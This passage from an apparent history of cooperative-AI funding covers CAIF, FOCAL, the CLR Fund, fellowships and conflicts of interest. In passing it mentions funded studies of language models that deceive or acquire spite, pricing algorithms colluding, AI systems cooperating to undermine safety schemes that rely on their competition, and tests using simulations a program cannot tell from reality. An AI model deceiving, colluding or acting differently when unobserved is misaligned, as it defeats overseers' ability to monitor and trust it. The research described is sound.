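In May 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation listed six trustees, four of whom had co-written the *Nature* commentary. Dafoe and Graepel work at Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins. The other two were Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. Tang and Graepel had joined in 2025. Clifton's seat gives the donor a say in how CAIF spends its money. In 2020 he published a research agenda on cooperation and conflict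 involving very advanced AI, the subject that connects CLR's work with CAIF's.

Some people have worked for both CAIF and CLR, but the two are not formally affiliated. CAIF's mission is broader than preventing suffering, and its founders worried about several kinds of catastrophe. One person who worked for both expected most of CAIF's grants and staff time to go to machine learning. Game theory and decision theory would be part of a programme that also included the social and natural sciences.

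CAIF judges proposals by three criteria common in effective altruism: how important the work is, whether someone would do it anyway, and how likely it is to make progress. It also prefers research that improves AI systems' ability to cooperate more than their ability to do harm. For example, a system that understands others well may be better at both cooperating with them and deceiving them, and one that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat.

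Much of the theory in this history would only partly pass that last test. Program equilibrium, for example, can sustain mutual cooperation but also many outcomes that are bad for everyone. A theory of surrogate goals has a better claim to passing, since its purpose is to make threats less harmful when someone carries them out.

### Paying for FOCAL

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* describe $500,000 for FOCAL as CAIF's first major grant and add that CERR would provide another $3 million, which makes CAIF's share one seventh of the total. CERR made its commitment to Carnegie Mellon in September 2021, when Conitzer was still at Duke and Oxford.

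This was a lot of money for one professor's group. Conitzer had received $200,000 from FLI in 2015 and $400,000 from the National Science Foundation in 2018. CHAI's first grant from Open Philanthropy was larger, at $5.56 million, but it funded a centre with several professors and a much wider range of subjects. FOCAL's purpose was closer to the questions in this history. The Cooperative AI Foundation says the laboratory aims to lay "the foundations of decision and game theory" that would help advanced machines cooperate.

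When it began, FOCAL advertised for a postdoctoral fellow and encouraged prospective doctoral students to apply to Carnegie Mellon's computer science department. It has also run workshops, an online seminar series and visitor programmes. In spring 2025 it offered a course on the foundations of cooperative AI, which FOCAL describes as a bit broader than its own research. Neither funder's announcement breaks down the money by activity, so the cost to them of a single doctoral place or seminar is unclear.

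The laboratory's members have included Oesterheld, Cooper and Emanuel Tewolde. Tewolde, a doctoral student, has a different background from the other two. On his website, he lists algorithmic game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning as his interests, and optimization and computational complexity theory among the methods he likes. He held a CAIF doctoral fellowship in 2025. Students like him can work on problems that came from decision theory without taking a side in the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

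Conitzer was already interested in decision theory and working with Oesterheld before this funding. The funding gave them a laboratory with a name, staff and a teaching programme, which made work on the subject less dependent on Conitzer's other grants.

### Why the laboratory studies cooperation

In 2023 Conitzer and Oesterheld set out a research agenda at AAAI, one of the main AI conferences. In the paper, they thanked CAIF and Polaris Ventures for support. Several of the results they cite predate the laboratory, including Conitzer's work from 2015 and 2017.

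They worried that automated systems that each behave sensibly could cause disasters when they interact. In a talk in December 2023, Conitzer gave the example of two Amazon booksellers who used algorithms to price a book about the genetics of flies. One charged slightly less than its competitor, and the other charged about 1.27 times its competitor's price, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 26%. At that rate, a price that started at $35 would pass $24 million in fewer than 60 rounds, and the book's price did reach about $24 million. A more serious case was the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms played a major part in a sudden 9% fall in the Dow Jones index.

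Giving each system nearly the right goal may not prevent this. Suppose two AI systems each provide half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half. Each system's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, which they split if they choose the same. If both choose 7, they get 9 each. One can get 10 by dropping to 6, which leaves the other with 6. The other then does best by dropping to 5. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0 and get 2 each.

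The same race to the bottom follows even with a tiny bonus if the quality levels are close together. Starting from a tie, a system that undercuts by one step loses that step and gains half the bonus, so it benefits whenever the step is smaller than half the bonus. These systems may not seem well aligned, because a bonus of 4 is large compared with a maximum quality of 7, but the result doesn't require a bonus that large.

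Their agenda has six topics. Two are clearly decision theory, and a third is partly so.

| Topic | Main question | Decision theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games | When will players cooperate because they expect to meet again? | No |
| Disarmament | Can players give up harmful options one step at a time? | No |
| Copies | Should an agent cooperate with a near-copy of itself? | Yes |
| Reading code | How can programs cooperate if they can read each other? | Partly |
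| Self-locating beliefs | How should an agent reason if it may be one of several copies or a simulation? | Yes |
| Equilibrium selection | Which of several stable outcomes should players aim for? | No |

### The topics from game theory

Repetition is the usual explanation for why people cooperate in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players cooperate until one of them defects, after which both defect forever. Suppose also that each player values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. With the payoffs used earlier in this history, cooperating forever is worth 2/(1 − γ) and defecting immediately is worth 3 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation is at least as good if γ is one half or more.

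This doesn't help in a game that people play only once, such as a nuclear war. It can also break down suddenly. In 2015 Catherine Moon and Conitzer studied players in a social network, where news of a defection spreads and other players join in punishing the defector. They found a way to calculate the largest group that could keep cooperating. In their experiments, gradual changes in conditions could shrink this group from everyone to no one.

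Players who will play a game only once may be able to make it less dangerous beforehand. Yuan Deng and Conitzer compared this to nuclear disarmament, in which each side removes a few warheads and lets the other check before continuing. The order has to be right, because a player who does better by stopping halfway will stop. Working out whether a good sequence exists is computationally hard in general. Cooperation is easier to reach if players can also give up particular ways of randomizing between their options. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this would suit AI, since programmers could take turns adding lines of code that rule out those ways of randomizing.

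Equilibrium selection matters for all the other topics because most methods for sustaining cooperation also sustain worse outcomes. If each of two players picks the equilibrium it slightly prefers, their combined choices may not be an equilibrium. Finding the best equilibrium is generally harder than finding just one, and standard learning methods often settle on mutual defection. People building AI systems have to get those systems to agree on a good equilibrium, whereas an economist who only wants to predict what will happen can list all the possible equilibria.

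### Copies, open code and simulations

The agenda's discussion of copies describes the dispute between CDT and EDT without taking a side. Conitzer and Oesterheld complain that the philosophical literature gives little help to someone who wants to build an agent that follows EDT. Researchers had already found that one common type of learning agent behaves more like a causal reasoner, while some other learning methods lead to evidential behavior. Conitzer and Oesterheld wanted to know whether agents could learn to cooperate with near-copies in complicated situations where the players have different roles.

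The section on open code uses a prisoner's dilemma between two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to spend. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar and does not care about the other town. If both pay for street cleaning, each gets 30,000 units. If both pay for work on global warming, each gets 40,000, because it also benefits from the other's donation. But if one pays for street cleaning and the other pays for work on global warming, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000.

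If AI systems with public code manage the funds, they can use the methods of program equilibrium. Each fund probably has some code specific to its own causes, so checking for identical text would work badly, and the authors turn to proofs and to Oesterheld's method of simulation. Because these methods leave the rational choice to whoever submits the program, the authors would also like a theory of how the program itself should reason, which is a question in decision theory. Ideally, they would like a learning system that could discover a strategy like Oesterheld's without help.

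The agenda introduces self-locating beliefs by adapting the Sleeping Beauty problem to a car. The car's AI takes control only in an emergency and keeps no record of it afterwards. Half of all drivers are good and will have one emergency, and the other half are bad and will have two. When the AI takes control, halfers and thirders disagree about how likely its driver is to be good, just as they do about Beauty's coin.

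Which answer leads to better decisions depends on the decision theory, so comparing decisions does not settle this. A halfer who follows EDT is right to refuse the earlier bet, which wins $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails. A thirder who follows CDT values the present bet at (1/3) × $3 − (2/3) × $2, or about −$0.33, and also refuses. Conitzer and Oesterheld's rough rule is that thirders do well with CDT and halfers with EDT, although the exact version of each theory matters.

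The same question arises for a program that may be running inside another player's simulation. One example is the trust game, which Conitzer had planned to study with FLI's money. Suppose the first player can give the second $10, which becomes $30. The first player simulates the second beforehand and hands over the money only if the simulated player returns $15 every time. A program that receives the $30 can't tell whether it is the real second player or a simulated one.

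If the player is a simulation, keeping the money costs the real player the $15 profit it would otherwise have made. If the player is real, returning $15 costs it $15. A causal reasoner that expects its other versions to return the money should therefore do the same if it is probably a simulation. If it thinks it is equally likely to be any of the versions, the probability that it is a simulation is exactly one half with one simulation and two thirds with two. The first player also chooses how often to run a simulation, and the agenda leaves open how to model this choice and what the equilibria are.

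A regulator could use the idea to control trading programs by running copies of them in a simulated market and charging their owners real fines when the copies use banned strategies. If a program can't tell the simulated market from the real one, it has a reason to follow the rules in both.

The agenda brings together research from most of the groups in this history. It cites the FairBot paper, Critch's work, an introduction to embedded agency by Demski and Garrabrant, "Cheating Death in Damascus" and Clifton's agenda, alongside standard work in economics and philosophy. In 2012 a LessWrong contributor had discovered almost by accident that academics already studied program equilibrium. By 2023 two computer scientists cited both the LessWrong and the academic work in the same paragraph at a major AI conference.

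Vincent Conitzer argues in the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Vincent Conitzer* that people too often imagine AI agents as similar to humans. Very different agents might avoid some of the usual failures of cooperation, but researchers would then have to give up many of their intuitions about game theory, decision theory and even how to form beliefs. LessWrong writers had made a similar argument since 2009, though they usually began by asking which choice is rational, while the agenda begins with how to get a good result from several systems.

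Cooperation between AI systems is not always desirable. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that companies' pricing algorithms might cooperate to keep prices high, and that some proposals for AI safety depend on systems competing with each other. They expect much of the same research to be useful for preventing cooperation.

### What CAIF has funded

The second grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) went to machine learning and helped Jakob Foerster's new laboratory at Oxford hire its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. By July 2025 CAIF had published details of 17 research grants, and four more from that year were still to come.

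The table groups the 17 grants by main subject. They total about $3.7 million at rounded exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and $0.10 to the Swedish krona.

| Main subject | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 10 | $2,031,000 | 55% |
| Human judgement and negotiation | 2 | $714,000 | 19% |
| Decision theory and foundations of game theory | 2 | $624,000 | 17% |
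| Voting, coercion and international security | 3 | $335,000 | 9% |

These figures fit the early expectation that most of the money would go to machine learning. The largest grant in that group gave Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine $450,000 to study how language models negotiate, deceive and cooperate. Another paid for a 2023 NeurIPS contest organised by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the former CHAI student. In it, 117 teams submitted agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The larger of the two grants for studies of people gave Stanford researchers $500,000 to find out how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another.

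Besides FOCAL's, the only grant in the foundations group is $123,682 for Joseph Halpern, the Cornell computer scientist who wrote about translucent players. He is trying to define what it means for agents to intend something, alone or together. His project belongs to the foundations of game theory but has no obvious connection with Newcomb's problem. Of the 17 grant descriptions, only FOCAL's mentions decision theory, and FOCAL's grant makes up 14% of the total funding.

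Two Harvard projects could arguably be counted as foundations, which would raise that group's share to 27%. One studies how agents respond to a leader who commits to a strategy first. It is partly game theory, though its main aim is to develop learning methods. The other combines people's preferences by voting and similar rules.

CAIF's grants also show only part of what its donor, CERR, funded. Adding CERR's $3 million for FOCAL to the table would raise the share for foundations to 54%. CERR invested heavily in decision theory and game theory at Carnegie Mellon, much more than CAIF did, while CAIF supported a wider field in which these were a minor subject. Including CERR's many other grants would change the proportions again.

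Several grants went to people close to the foundation, as often happens in a small field. Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques are listed among CAIF's seven advisers. CLR received about £74,000 for a project by Mia Taylor on whether AI systems can acquire goals such as spite from their training data. The project addresses a long-standing concern of CLR's, but its method is to train models and observe them, without using a theory of rational choice.

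### The 2026 call

On 11 June 2026 CAIF announced its largest funding programme so far, worth up to $10 million, almost three times the value of the 17 grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) lists the partners as Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation; Google DeepMind; and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Google's charitable arm also supports the programme. Cooperative AI now has backing from well outside the group that paid for FOCAL.

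The call is about large numbers of AI agents that belong to different people or companies and share digital systems. Most current groups of agents work for a single owner. CAIF expects companies to solve some of the problems that arise when the owners differ, and wants to fund research that companies would neglect. Applicants could request up to $300,000, or up to $1 million for larger projects, by 9 August.

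The first of the four areas covers realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces. The second covers research on how groups of agents behave, including how they fail or acquire abilities that their members lack. The third covers methods for monitoring agents in use and limiting the harm they do together. The fourth covers testing the systems that agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments.

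None of the four stated priorities mentions decision theory. It probably fits best with the work on commitments, because a protocol that lets one agent verify what another will do creates the conditions that program equilibrium describes. A researcher could use that theory to look for ways such a protocol might support threats as well as agreements. Judging by the priorities, an application purely about whether CDT or EDT is right would have little chance.

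The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026. Its posts up to 9 September include no list of winners. The 9 September post is titled "A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure: Enabling Rational Cooperation Among LLM Agents", so the foundation still asks when cooperation is rational, though now mainly about language models.

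## Stipends, fellowships and internships for students

CAIF's research grants go mostly to established researchers, but several funders in this history also pay students directly, usually in much smaller amounts. A doctoral student in computer science normally lives on a supervisor's grant, which limits the choice of topic, or on a teaching job, which takes time. A student with outside money needs neither, and the supervisor can take on that student at little cost without having to share the funder's aims.

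*CLR Fund*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of its grants to outside researchers, includes a typical case of student support. In August 2020 the fund paid $36,081 so that Anthony DiGiovanni, a doctoral student in statistics at the University of Michigan, would not have to teach an introductory class for one semester. Of this, $10,800 was for living costs and the rest was for tuition. DiGiovanni expected to gain about 15 hours of research time a week for 15 weeks, at a cost to the fund of about $160 an hour. The cost is high partly because universities often waive tuition for students who teach. His supervisor agreed that teaching the class would have been worse for his career. The fund renewed the grant twice, bringing the total to $83,343.

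Students may also need money because of the topic they have chosen. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, describes a $90,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to Chad DeChant, a final-year doctoral student at Columbia University. He had changed supervisors to study how AI agents could report accurately on their own actions, and his new supervisor had no grant to pay him from. The same fund gave David Reber, another Columbia student, $20,000 to free up time for reading about AI safety. It decided against replacing his teaching, partly because it thought teaching was useful to him at that stage.

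### What the CLR Fund has paid for

The CLR Fund lists 46 grants between September 2018 and March 2026, worth about $1.64 million at the exchange rates used earlier for CAIF's grants. Ten of them, worth about $493,000 (30% of the total), have a stated purpose in decision theory or game theory.

| Recipient | First paid | Amount | Purpose | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Nov 2018 | $27,450 | Time off teaching to study acausal interactions between AI systems | Decision theory |
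| Arif Ahmed | Oct 2019 | $81,503 | Time off teaching for research on EDT | Decision theory |
| Miles Tidmarsh and three others | Dec 2019 | $20,000 | Models of cooperation in races to build powerful technology | Game theory |
| Nisan Stiennon | May 2021 | $81,000 | What it means for two agents to cooperate | Game theory |
| University of Michigan | Oct 2021 | $251,060 | Michael Wellman's research on bargaining agents | Game theory |
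| Sylvester Kollin | May 2023 | £3,000 | Updatelessness and choice over time | Decision theory |
| Nathaniel Sauerberg | Sept 2023 | $15,277 | Time off teaching to study safe Pareto improvements | Game theory |
| Paul Rapoport | Oct 2023 | $9,000 | Games between "infra-Bayesian" agents | Game theory |
| Sung En Chiang | Sept 2024 | £2,000 | Cheating in safe Pareto improvements | Game theory |
| Tim Parker | Mar 2026 | £1,200 | Acausal interactions between AI agents | Decision theory |

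Acausal interactions occur between agents who can't affect each other but can reason about each other's actions, like the distant civilisations in Oesterheld's 2017 paper. Only four of the grants, totalling 7% of the fund's money, are for decision theory in the narrow sense.

The count leaves out four people whom the fund paid to study for degrees in related fields: Oesterheld ($100,000), Johannes Treutlein ($144,579), DiGiovanni, and Julia Karbing (£10,355), who was studying machine learning and the safety of systems with several agents. Including them would bring the share to about half. The count also leaves out a grant to Lukas Holter Melgaard for summarising infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how an agent should learn and choose when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly.

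Ahmed, the Cambridge philosopher who had co-organised the 2015 conference on self-prediction, planned to use his year to write another academic book on EDT. In 2021 Cambridge University Press published his short book "Evidential Decision Theory", which may be the one he had planned. Kokotajlo was a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and the fund expected its grant to double the hours he could spend on research. He later became CLR's lead researcher.

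Stiennon took part in MIRI's 2013 decision theory workshop and later went to Google. The grant let him spend a year proving theorems about programs that can read each other's code, using tools such as reflective oracles. Without it, he would have had to work in industry. The Future of Life Institute lists him as a postdoctoral fellow at CHAI from 2022, so he returned to a university after the grant, though there is no evidence that the grant got him the post.

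The Michigan grant accounts for half of the $493,000 and is much more like a normal research grant. Over two years it paid for some of Wellman's time, one graduate student, part of a senior scientist's time, travel and computing. The fund hoped the project would lead machine learning researchers to give bargaining more attention, although its managers disagreed about the project's merit.

The fund lists a resulting publication for only one of the ten, Rapoport's "Infra-bayesian Agents Play Population Games for Fabulous Prizes", but the list does not include everything the others produced. The fund paid Sauerberg to study how cryptographic commitments could make safe Pareto improvements possible, and in 2025 he and Oesterheld wrote a closely related paper on safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises the other players can check afterwards.

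### The Long-Term Future Fund

Judging by two of its rounds, the Long-Term Future Fund rarely pays for decision theory. The fund's *November 2020* (2020) reports 11 grants worth up to $505,000 in total, none of them for decision theory or game theory. The closest was $100,000 for Kosoy to develop a mathematical theory of very capable AI and how to align it. The fund supported 34 recipients in its late 2021 round. Three of its managers, Evan Hubinger, Asya Bergal and Adam Gleave, assessed 23 of the published grants, whose subjects included voting reform and surviving a nuclear winter, but none of the 23 had decision theory as its stated purpose.

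The fund has supported other relevant work, including Cole Wyeth's research on reflective oracles. It also pays for doctorates. In 2020 it offered Richard Ngo up to $150,000 for a doctorate at Cambridge on the analogy between human and artificial intelligence, because he had applied too late for the university's own funding.

### Four programmes

The funders above decide on one application at a time. Four other programmes take students in groups.

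| Programme | Who pays | What students get | Who is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLR summer fellowship | CLR | £4,925 a month for eight weeks (2026) | People interested in reducing suffering, with no formal qualifications required |
| CHAI internship | Open Philanthropy, among others | $5,000 a month in person or $3,500 remotely, for 12 to 16 weeks (2023) | People with technical skills who want to move into AI safety |
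| FLI doctoral fellowship | FLI, with the Beneficial AI Foundation | Five years' tuition, $40,000 a year and $10,000 for expenses | Doctoral students working on existential risks from AI |
| CAIF doctoral fellowship | CAIF | Support during a doctorate | Students working on cooperation and systems with several agents |

The Center on Long-Term Risk has run its summer fellowship every year since 2020. In 2022 it received 81 applications and made ten offers, according to its *Summer Research Fellowship 2023*. Applicants for 2023 could choose among several mentors with an interest in decision theory. Abram Demski offered to supervise work on decision theory and the foundations of agency, and Emery Cooper on bargaining and on cooperation between distant agents who reason alike. DiGiovanni, by then also a mentor, suggested projects on programs that read each other's code. Oesterheld was willing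 to supervise work on any of his academic interests.

Like MIRI's workshops, the summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) seems to have been better at recruiting for its host than at placing people in universities. Of the seven former fellows whose next steps are given on CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship* page, three joined its staff, two received CLR Fund grants for self-study, and two continued their doctorates. CLR reports that most of the researchers it hired in the last four years had been summer fellows. Of the seven published projects it lists, the closest to this report's subject is a paper by Julian Stastny and others on cooperation between parties who disagree about what is fair, which they presented at two NeurIPS workshops in 2021.

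CHAI's interns work at a university for a few months. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 over two years for their stipends, software and computing, after an earlier grant in February 2022. The money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Critch helped found and that assists academic research groups. At the rates given in *CHAI internship applications are open (due Nov 13)*, the $500,000 would cover 27 to 36 internships in Berkeley if CHAI spent it all on stipends.

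CHAI's internship required a background in mathematics and computer science and gave each intern a mentor and a project, which might lead to a workshop or conference paper (CHAI 2020). The project's subject depends on the mentor. An intern working with Critch could study open-source game theory, but most of CHAI's researchers work on other topics.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) programme is the most generous. FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 17 fellows in the classes of 2022 to 2026, including Treutlein in 2022 and Oesterheld in 2023. Oesterheld's listing is therefore for a personal fellowship, named after the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, not a research grant for FOCAL. He had started his doctorate five years earlier, but the programme also accepts existing students who would otherwise lack funding for this kind of work. FLI gives his subject as the safety of multi-agent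 systems and cooperative AI.

The fellowship and the $100,000 from the CLR Fund paid for at least part of Oesterheld's doctorate. The CLR Fund gave its money in two equal parts, intending it to give him more time for research and let him visit collaborators more often. The fund already expected him to follow Conitzer to Carnegie Mellon.

FLI fellows must also agree to give half their pay to charity if they join a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic within two years of finishing. FLI wants to keep the field free of financial conflicts of interest.

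The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) chose its first doctoral fellows in January 2025. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 16, selected from 177 applications. CAIF's staff and outside experts judged each applicant's proposal, academic record and interest in cooperation between AI systems. Two of the fellows, Emanuel Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker, are Conitzer's students at FOCAL. Two other fellows, Sauerberg and Karbing, had received CLR Fund grants. Several fellows work on game theory, but none of their biographies mentions decision theory. It is too early to judge the programme by its publications, since some of the fellows had only just begun their doctorates.

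### Johannes Treutlein

Treutlein is the best-documented case of a student who went from a stipend to publications in this area. He had worked for CLR, and by June 2020 he had written a paper on a wager in favour of EDT with four co-authors, including Oesterheld and the philosopher William MacAskill.

The paper concerns someone who is unsure whether CDT or EDT is right. Suppose she is 90% confident in CDT, which favours an act that does 1 unit more good than the alternative. EDT favours the alternative because a thousand similar people will probably choose as she does, and each of them would do 1 unit more good that way. Weighted by her confidence in each theory, the advantage of the first act is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the advantage of the alternative is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. She should therefore follow EDT even though she thinks it is probably wrong. A critic can object that the two theories measure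 value differently, so these numbers can't be compared.

On 29 June 2020 the CLR Fund awarded Treutlein 129,784 Canadian dollars (about $95,600) for a master's degree in computer science at the University of Toronto. Tuition accounted for 42% of this. The pandemic delayed his start by several months, so the fund gave him another $24,186 that November, and in March 2022 it paid for seven more months. His degree was to focus on how several AI systems learn together, which was also part of CLR's research agenda. The fund hoped he would occasionally contribute to work on large-scale suffering, but did not expect him to make it his main subject.

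His paper on coordination, written with Dennis, Oesterheld and Foerster, came out in 2021. In August 2022 CHAI (2022) announced that he was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. FLI and Open Philanthropy had both made him a fellow, and Open Philanthropy wrote that they split the cost of the fellows they shared. In 2023 NeurIPS accepted his paper with Oesterheld, Conitzer, Foerster and Roger Grosse on cooperation between similar programs.

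Grosse is a computer scientist at Toronto who works mainly on neural networks. His co-authorship suggests that the work began while Treutlein was studying there with CLR funding. If so, a grant from an organisation concerned with suffering led to a paper on a Newcomb-like problem at a major machine learning conference, with a co-author who had no evident interest in the funder's aims.

Treutlein was already writing about EDT before he received the grant, so the idea did not come from it. The grant gave him a place in a computer science department and time to learn machine learning. He might have found both without CLR, because several competitive master's and doctoral programmes had admitted him. His later funding did not depend on decision theory. Future of Life Institute's *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (2022) gives his subject as how AI systems come to pursue goals during training, and whether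 they keep those goals in new situations.

### A small circle of funders and students

Many of the same people appear in these programmes as students, advisers and funders. Oesterheld worked at CLR from 2016 to 2018, received CLR funding in 2021 and was one of its mentors in 2023. Cooper, who helped decide on his grant, later joined him at FOCAL and still helps manage the CLR Fund. Lewis Hammond, a former CLR summer fellow, is CAIF's research director and signed its announcement of the 16 doctoral fellows. Seven of those fellows were connected to CAIF through their job, their supervisor or a visit to FOCAL, counting supervisors who advise CAIF or whose work it has funded.

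Critics could reasonably object that such a group will fund its own questions and then treat the resulting papers as evidence that the questions matter. The CLR Fund's account of the Ahmed grant gives this objection some support, because one reason it lists is the value of making academic philosophers more aware of the failings of causal reasoning. The fund had therefore taken a side in the dispute it was paying someone to study. None of its 46 stated purposes is to defend CDT, though it may be that nobody applied for money to do so.

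The managers also have a practical reason to choose people they know, since checking a stranger's ability may take more time than a small grant justifies. The Center on Long-Term Risk said when explaining the grant to Treutlein that "grants in our existing network are particularly cost-effective for us to make". The problem is worse when the work is specialised. Oliver Habryka, who assessed Kosoy's application for the Long-Term Future Fund, admitted that he did not fully understand her research and relied mainly on references from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and independent researchers in the same field.

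The funders have rules about conflicts of interest. The CLR Fund, for example, doesn't make grants to CLR or its affiliated projects. Its three managers decide by simple majority. The fund disclosed in its notes on Treutlein and Tobias Pulver, who studied politics in Zurich, that both used to work for CLR and that two managers had worked with them. The third manager supported both grants, but the other two could have approved them alone. The note on Oesterheld's grant does not mention his time at CLR. The managers may still have discussed it, since the notes include only what the fund chose to publish.

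Funders also used outside reviewers to check applications. When a doctoral student asked for anonymity in 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund had Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no connection to the fund, review the grant. The CLR Fund gave Tidmarsh and his colleagues $20,000 of the $75,000 they had requested, after one reviewer was tentatively negative and another doubted that much could be learned about AI races from their kind of model. CAIF also used outside experts, although one of the fellows it chose, Chandler Smith, was its own research engineer. Its announcement mentions his job but doesn't explain how CAIF handled his application.

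These measures make it harder to favour a friend. They have much less effect on which questions get funded, because a manager with no personal tie to an applicant may still think that EDT is important and that most philosophers have neglected it.

Peer review is a better answer to that part of the objection. The reviewers at NeurIPS, AAAI and the *Philosophical Quarterly* had no stake in CLR's agenda, and they accepted papers by Oesterheld and his co-authors. Their decisions are good evidence that the work was competent and new enough to interest specialists in several fields. But reviewers don't ask whether the money would have done more good elsewhere, and they never see the projects that funders turned down. Peer review also provides no check on grants without a known paper.

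The circle's interests can also change quickly. Up to the end of 2021, the CLR Fund made five grants for decision theory and game theory, totalling about $461,000, or 40% of its spending. It has made five more since then, totalling about $32,000, or 7% of its spending over that time. For its *Summer Research Fellowship 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk mainly sought people to study how language models develop malicious traits such as spite, though it still welcomed work on safe Pareto improvements. FLI is not taking applications for its doctoral fellowships in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and has not said when it will reopen them.
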